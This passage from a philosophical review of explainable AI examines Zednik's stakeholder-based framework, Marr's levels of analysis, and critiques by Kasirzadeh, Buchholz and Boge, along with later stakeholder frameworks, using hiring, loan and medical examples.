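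In their hiring example, a rejected candidate who wants to know whether she was treated fairly must be able to assess what led to the rejection, especially whether a protected attribute such as her sex played a part. An auditor must be able to predict that the system will keep meeting a chosen standard of fairness, and a developer must be able to intervene if it fails to do so.

This list could provide a test that Zednik's framework lacks. He said which question each stakeholder needs answered, but not how to tell whether an answer had worked. In his loan example, the executor needs only to recognise that an output of 0.794 means high risk, and the bank could quickly check this by asking her. Zednik classed her question with the regulator's as a why-question, although the regulator has to assess the whole system for discrimination. The two need very different abilities, and an explanation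 that satisfied one might be useless to the other.

### What became of Marr's levels

These authors drew on Zednik's account of stakeholders more than on his cognitive science. Erasmus and colleagues, Nyrup and Robinson, and Páez in his later chapter all cite Zednik, but none cites Marr. Nyrup and Robinson come closest to using the cognitive science, but they only report his distinction between what- and why-questions and do not build on it.

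Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach used Marr's levels in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, apparently independently of Zednik, since they cite Páez but not him. They matched the levels to three kinds of transparency distinguished by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, rather than to different people. They paired understanding a model's parts with Marr's top level, understanding its algorithm with the middle level, and being able to simulate the whole model with the bottom level. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, and two of the pairs fit badly. A model's parameters and calculations are part of *how* it works, which is Marr's middle level, not his top one. The bottom level concerns the hardware a model runs on, which has little to do with whether a person can work through the model.

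Another passage they take from Marr suits Zednik's purposes better. Marr wrote that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, because the structure of feathers makes sense only in light of aerodynamics. Zednik made much the same point about stakeholders who need to look at a system's environment.

Researchers now pursue how-questions through mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of computations that a network has learned. Speith and colleagues describe an attempt by Nick Cammarata and others to understand a network well enough to rebuild it by setting the connection weights by hand. This is a harder test than the one in Zednik's example of the church pictures. Switching off a group of units and seeing the trees disappear shows that the units matter, but rebuilding them requires knowing how they work. A successful attempt also counts against Páez's claim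 that people can't trace what a network does through its hidden layers, at least for the rebuilt part.

Zednik's definition of why-questions is harder to defend. He wrote that the tank-spotting network's "reasons" had nothing to do with tanks, as though answering a why-question revealed the system's reason for its output. But by his definition, the answer shows only whether the system's function *f* tracks a regularity *f′* in the world, and two systems can track the same regularity by different means. Suppose that a bank's low-income customers all live in one district, where none of its other customers live. A system that refuses people with low incomes and a system that refuses people from that district will make the same decision about every customer and match the real risks equally well. Only the first refuses an applicant because of her income. To tell the systems apart, someone has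 to enter a combination that no customer has presented, such as a low income and an address elsewhere. Zednik assigned this kind of investigation of *f* to what-questions, so the applicant needs the answer to a what-question too, although he thought a why-question was enough for her.

Both answers together may still leave something out. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. Its rule turns out to depend on how busy a car park is in another part of the city. The rule is simple, and anyone can recognise a car park. An investigator who confirms that the car park and the junction fill up in sequence, and that the system tracks this, has answered Zednik's why-question. But she still doesn't know what connects the two, so she can't say whether the predictions will stay accurate after the next roadworks.

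## Kasirzadeh, Buchholz and Boge on whether stakeholder roles are enough

Authors who cite Zednik often do so in a single sentence. Some list his paper with Krishnan's and Páez's among works that try to distinguish explanation, interpretation and understanding. Others cite it for the point that different people have different questions about the same system. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) do this in *What do algorithms explain?* before turning to the questions of a single user. Kasirzadeh, Buchholz and Boge examine his use of stakeholder roles more critically. They agree that explanations should suit their audience, but doubt that a list of roles settles what people should be told.

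### Values and missing stakeholders

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, criticises Zednik for considering what people need to know but not the social and ethical values by which they judge an explanation. Kasirzadeh also objects that Zednik's six roles leave out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists.

Kasirzadeh's example is Nora, a competent job applicant whom a company rejects on an algorithm's recommendation. Nora wants a true explanation, not just a plausible one. Kasirzadeh divides the process behind the rejection into five stages: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the measured features used to represent Nora, and the output. A different choice at any stage might have changed the result, so each stage can help to explain it. Kasirzadeh argues that XAI researchers have mostly studied the learned function and how the output depends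 on particular features. Their methods may show that a feature correlates with rejection, or that changing it would change the result. They may also compare Nora with a similar candidate, such as Aron, who tended to stay longer in his jobs and was hired.

She adds three explanations that concern the system's design to these feature-based ones. The first is about the training data, which might cover only applicants under 24. The second is about representation, or which facts about Nora the company chose to measure and which it left out. The third is mathematical and describes what the engineers set the algorithm to optimise, such as a low probability that the new employee will quit.

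These six kinds of explanation are the "reasons" in her framework. For each, she lists the stakeholders likely to use it and value judgments that affect whether people should accept it. Suppose Nora has overcome very difficult circumstances, and her society thinks this kind of autonomy matters in hiring. If none of the measured features reflects that autonomy, people can reject an explanation based on those features, even if it correctly describes what the algorithm did.

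Kasirzadeh sometimes fails to separate a bad explanation from a bad decision. She writes that if the algorithm rejected Nora because Nora is a woman, this is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it. But the explanation tells Nora what she would need to know to sue, even though it doesn't justify the rejection. Zednik can reply that his framework concerns knowledge, and that people who have this knowledge can judge the decision by their own values.

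This reply is weaker when value judgments determine what a system measures. Kasirzadeh cites a study of systems meant to direct scarce healthcare to the patients who would benefit most. They used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of benefit, with harmful results for Black patients. Zednik's why-question concerns whether a system tracks a regularity in the world, and a system that predicts costs accurately would pass that test. An examiner who learned that the score represents costs would have the relevant fact, but she would see the problem only if she also asked whether costs are a fair measure of benefit, which none of Zednik's four questions prompts her to do.

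The missing stakeholders are easier to accommodate. Kasirzadeh calls them "normativity thinkers" and lists them beside five of her six kinds of explanation. Zednik's examiners already do some of their work. Examiners include regulators and lawyers who look for discrimination, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* mentions that they may develop legislation as well as enforce it, which would make some policy-makers examiners. Kasirzadeh's chart of stakeholders does not mention examiners. Other authors have widened a similar category. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) gives ethicists and politicians as examples of regulators, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) counts advocacy groups among "validators".

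Still, an examiner has an assigned task, such as checking a system against the law. A philosopher or sociologist may want to know whether the law is adequate, or whether an algorithm should make this kind of decision at all. Kasirzadeh describes a judge in Rhode Island who dismissed a speeding charge against a 96-year-old man. The man had been driving his son, who had cancer, to the doctor, and the judge called him "a good man". Kasirzadeh doubted that a neural network could learn to judge in this way. Language models can now take such circumstances into account, so her doubt is out of date, but a court would still have to decide whether to let them judge. Adding a seventh role to Zednik's list would not by itself add the question of whether an algorithm should decide to his four questions.

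### One applicant, two explanations

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objects that one person in a single role may want two different explanations. In his example, a loan applicant interested in machine learning may ask both why the bank refused her and how the system works inside. The answer to one question will not answer the other. He concludes that meeting the requirements of different stakeholders "can hardly be all there is" to choosing a suitable technique.

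His alternative rests on a principle of instrumental rationality: given a certain end, people ought to adopt certain means if and only if those means further it. Anyone choosing an XAI technique should therefore begin by specifying the *topic*, which is what they want to explain, and the *stakeholder*, the person they want to explain it to. Together these determine which *instrument* they ought to use. He later adds the *goal*, the further purpose that the explanation is meant to serve. On this account, XAI seeks to provide instruments that produce explanations of topic *t* for stakeholder *s* to achieve goal *g*. Buchholz analyses two well-known techniques as follows:

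| Technique | Topic | Stakeholder | Instrument | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions in a specific part of the data | Operators and executors | Local approximation of the complex model | Trust in the system |
| Counterfactual explanations | Relation between input and output | Decision-subjects | Counterfactual statements | Informing people, helping them contest decisions, and showing them how to get a different result |

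Another pair of techniques shows why he separates topics from stakeholders. Both produce sentences for operators or executors, but they address different topics and use different methods. One explains why an image classifier labelled a bird a Western Grebe by describing the bird's visible features, such as its long white neck. The other explains what a self-driving car is doing by drawing on the system's internal state, specifically the parts of the scene it is attending to.

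The objection applies only partly to Zednik. Buchholz groups him with those who "solely focus" on what different stakeholders require, but Zednik often assigned several kinds of question to one role. Creators, for instance, ask how- and where-questions, but they also need to ask what a system does so that they can decide which changes to make. Decision-subjects mainly ask why and occasionally where. He then judged each technique by the questions it can answer, not directly by the role of the person asking, so his questions serve much the same purpose as Buchholz's topics.

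Zednik was more restrictive about loan applicants, who he thought should get answers to why-questions but not to what- or how-questions. He could say that the curious applicant wants to learn about machine learning for its own sake, which is not part of being a decision-subject. He could also say that he had set aside differences in individual preferences.

One of Zednik's own examples causes more problems for him. He used the loan applicant whom the system had categorised as "foolhardy" to show what engineers can learn from how-questions. But the applicant can't dispute that classification unless she knows about it, so she needs the answer to a how-question to challenge a decision about herself, not to satisfy her curiosity.

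Buchholz's fourth element, the goal, also captures a difference that stakeholder roles do not. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. This may help her contest the decision, for instance if she really earns £45,000 and someone mistyped the figure. It is a less reliable guide to what she should do next, because it describes how the model responds to its inputs, not how one change in her life would affect others. If she moves to a better-paid job, she will have spent less time with her employer, and the system may refuse her for that instead. The topic, stakeholder and instrument are the same whether she wants to contest the decision or work out what to do next, but the explanation serves only the first goal well.

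Renftle and colleagues use the example of Alice, a curious email user whose spam filter has classified a message as spam, to show how many questions one person may reasonably have. They list seven she might ask, including why the filter classified this message as spam, how the filter works, whether it works like the one she used before, why it disagrees with her, and what distinguishes spam from normal email. Some of these questions are ambiguous. If Alice asks why the filter classified the message as it did, she may be satisfied to learn of a small change to the message's wording that would have altered the result. Or she may want a rule from which she could have predicted the result, which requires knowing something about how the filter treats other messages.

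They conclude that current XAI algorithms can answer only questions that reduce to how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. Therefore, even after a topic and a stakeholder are specified, there may be no suitable instrument. In other cases, there may be several. Buchholz expects that several instruments will often be suitable, but his principle does not rank the instruments that further an end. He says only that a more precise end will leave fewer of them.

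### Aims beyond explanation

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, a 2025 preprint, Boge asks why anyone wants to explain models that already work so well. His objection applies to Zednik and the other authors he groups under a "stakeholder perspective". It relies on the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate cause of a warbler's migration on a particular day is the arrival of cold air, and the ultimate cause is that it would find little food in winter. Similarly, the proximate aim of XAI may always be to explain some aspect of a model to someone, as Buchholz says. But the ultimate aim depends on the context in which people use the model, and it may have nothing to do with explanation.

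Boge's medical example comes from a conference where attendees imagined needing cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon, with a 15 per cent risk of death, or a robot, with a 2 per cent risk, but nobody knew how the robot worked and they could not ask questions about it. All but one chose the human. He infers that explanations in medical practice ultimately serve to gain patients' consent to the most reliable methods, or even to save lives.

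The attendees were making a hypothetical choice, and their answers do not show that an explanation would have changed their minds. The example also shows why judging explanations by their ultimate aim alone would be dangerous, since a reassuring falsehood might win patients' consent just as well as the truth. Zednik rules this out by requiring that people gain *knowledge* of a system.

For a legal and moral context, Boge borrows an example from Kevin Baum and colleagues. An automated hiring system ranks an applicant called April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman, and nobody seems responsible for excluding her. But if an XAI technique shows a human resources employee which factors influenced the ranking, he becomes responsible for what he decides to do about it. Boge argues that the ultimate aim in this context is to establish who is responsible and accountable.

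He claims that ultimate aims vary with the context, not with the individual stakeholder. His hiring example suggests that they vary with both. April may want the job or compensation, the employee may prefer to avoid responsibility, and a court may want to assign it to him. A list of roles helps distinguish these aims. But the example also reveals a weakness in Zednik's test of whether an explanation allows people to perform their roles. An explanation could help the employee process applications faster without making the hiring any fairer. To notice this, someone has to ask what purpose the employee's role should serve.

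Boge's main claim concerns science, where he thinks the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena, not models. Biologists who use a network to predict protein shapes, for example, want to understand proteins. XAI may help them by revealing how the network makes its predictions, since they may be able to use the same method themselves. Or it may identify the variables that matter, which they can use to build a separate model that explains the phenomenon. Physicists have tried the second approach, for example by turning what a network has learned into a readable formula, but they did so with benchmark data they already understood well. Scientists could also learn directly from a model's predictions without XAI, but Boge expects that they would understand the phenomenon much less well.

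Zednik had already moved in this direction in a 2022 paper on scientific exploration, where he and Hannes Boelsen argued that post hoc XAI techniques can help scientists refine the phenomena they study, find possible causal relationships to investigate and generate possible explanations. This gives XAI a use beyond making models less opaque. Such exploration produces hypotheses for later testing, which is more modest than the understanding Boge has in mind, but both papers treat knowledge of the model as a means to knowledge of the world.

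The scientific case is also close to Zednik's why-question, which concerns how a system's function *f* relates to a regularity *f′* in the environment. A bank regulator already has some idea of how income relates to risk and wants to know whether *f* tracks that relation. A scientist may instead trust *f* because it predicts well and use it to find out what *f′* is. Zednik's questions can therefore describe what she is looking for, but his roles are less helpful. She may build the model, run it and act on its output, which would make her creator, operator and executor at once, but none of these roles describes her aim of learning about proteins.

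### Later stakeholder frameworks

In *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2021) had already made people's aims central to a stakeholder model. They call these aims "desiderata", meaning stakeholders' "interests, goals, expectations, needs, and demands regarding artificial systems" (quoted in Boge). In their model, an XAI technique provides information that helps people understand the system, and this understanding helps satisfy their desiderata. The process can fail at any step. An applicant may receive accurate information that she can't follow, or she may understand why the bank refused her and still be no closer to fair treatment. The model thus allows for aims beyond explanation but still ties them to particular people.

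Boge's proposal, like Zednik's, starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity as relative to a person. Zednik then used the person's role to arrive at a question, and Boge also asks what people in that setting ultimately want to achieve.

More practical frameworks use similar schemes without citing Zednik. Dhar and colleagues advise designers to ask who needs an explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. For a system that detects early signs of disease, a designer would first ask whether the explanation is for a doctor or a patient, and then whether that person needs to know which features influenced one prediction or how often the system raises false alarms. Dhar and colleagues describe four overlapping roles (developers, operators, validators and subjects) by their typical goals, knowledge of the field and technical knowledge. They recommend counterfactuals for subjects,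 such as patients and bank customers, but recommend tracing a network's internal circuits only for developers.

This brings back the background knowledge that Zednik set aside, though only as an average for each role. Dhar and colleagues rate subjects low on both kinds of knowledge, which would be wrong for a patient who is also a doctor. They come closer to answering Kasirzadeh's complaint about values, because they ask designers to consider whose understanding an explanation favours and whether it hides who is accountable.

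Bello and colleagues propose three levels of explanation, unrelated to Marr's. At the first level, engineers produce an explanation that is faithful to the model and draws on knowledge of the field. At the second, users help to refine it interactively. At the third, a large language model puts it into plain language for people without expertise. A language model might take over part of the job that Zednik left to expert witnesses. But Bello and colleagues warn that language models can get facts wrong and amplify bias, and that they are hard to explain. They also acknowledge that their framework needs empirical testing.

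If each stakeholder receives a different explanation, the explanations may conflict. A bank might tell a refused applicant that her income decided the matter, and tell the regulator that her home address did. Each answer might satisfy the person who asked for it, but they can't both be right. Because all stakeholders are asking about the same model, *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes collecting explanatory information in a single record, maintained throughout the model's life and available to all of them. A shared record would let someone notice such a conflict. Its structure comes from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good scientific theory has to be right about what people can observe but need not be true in other respects.
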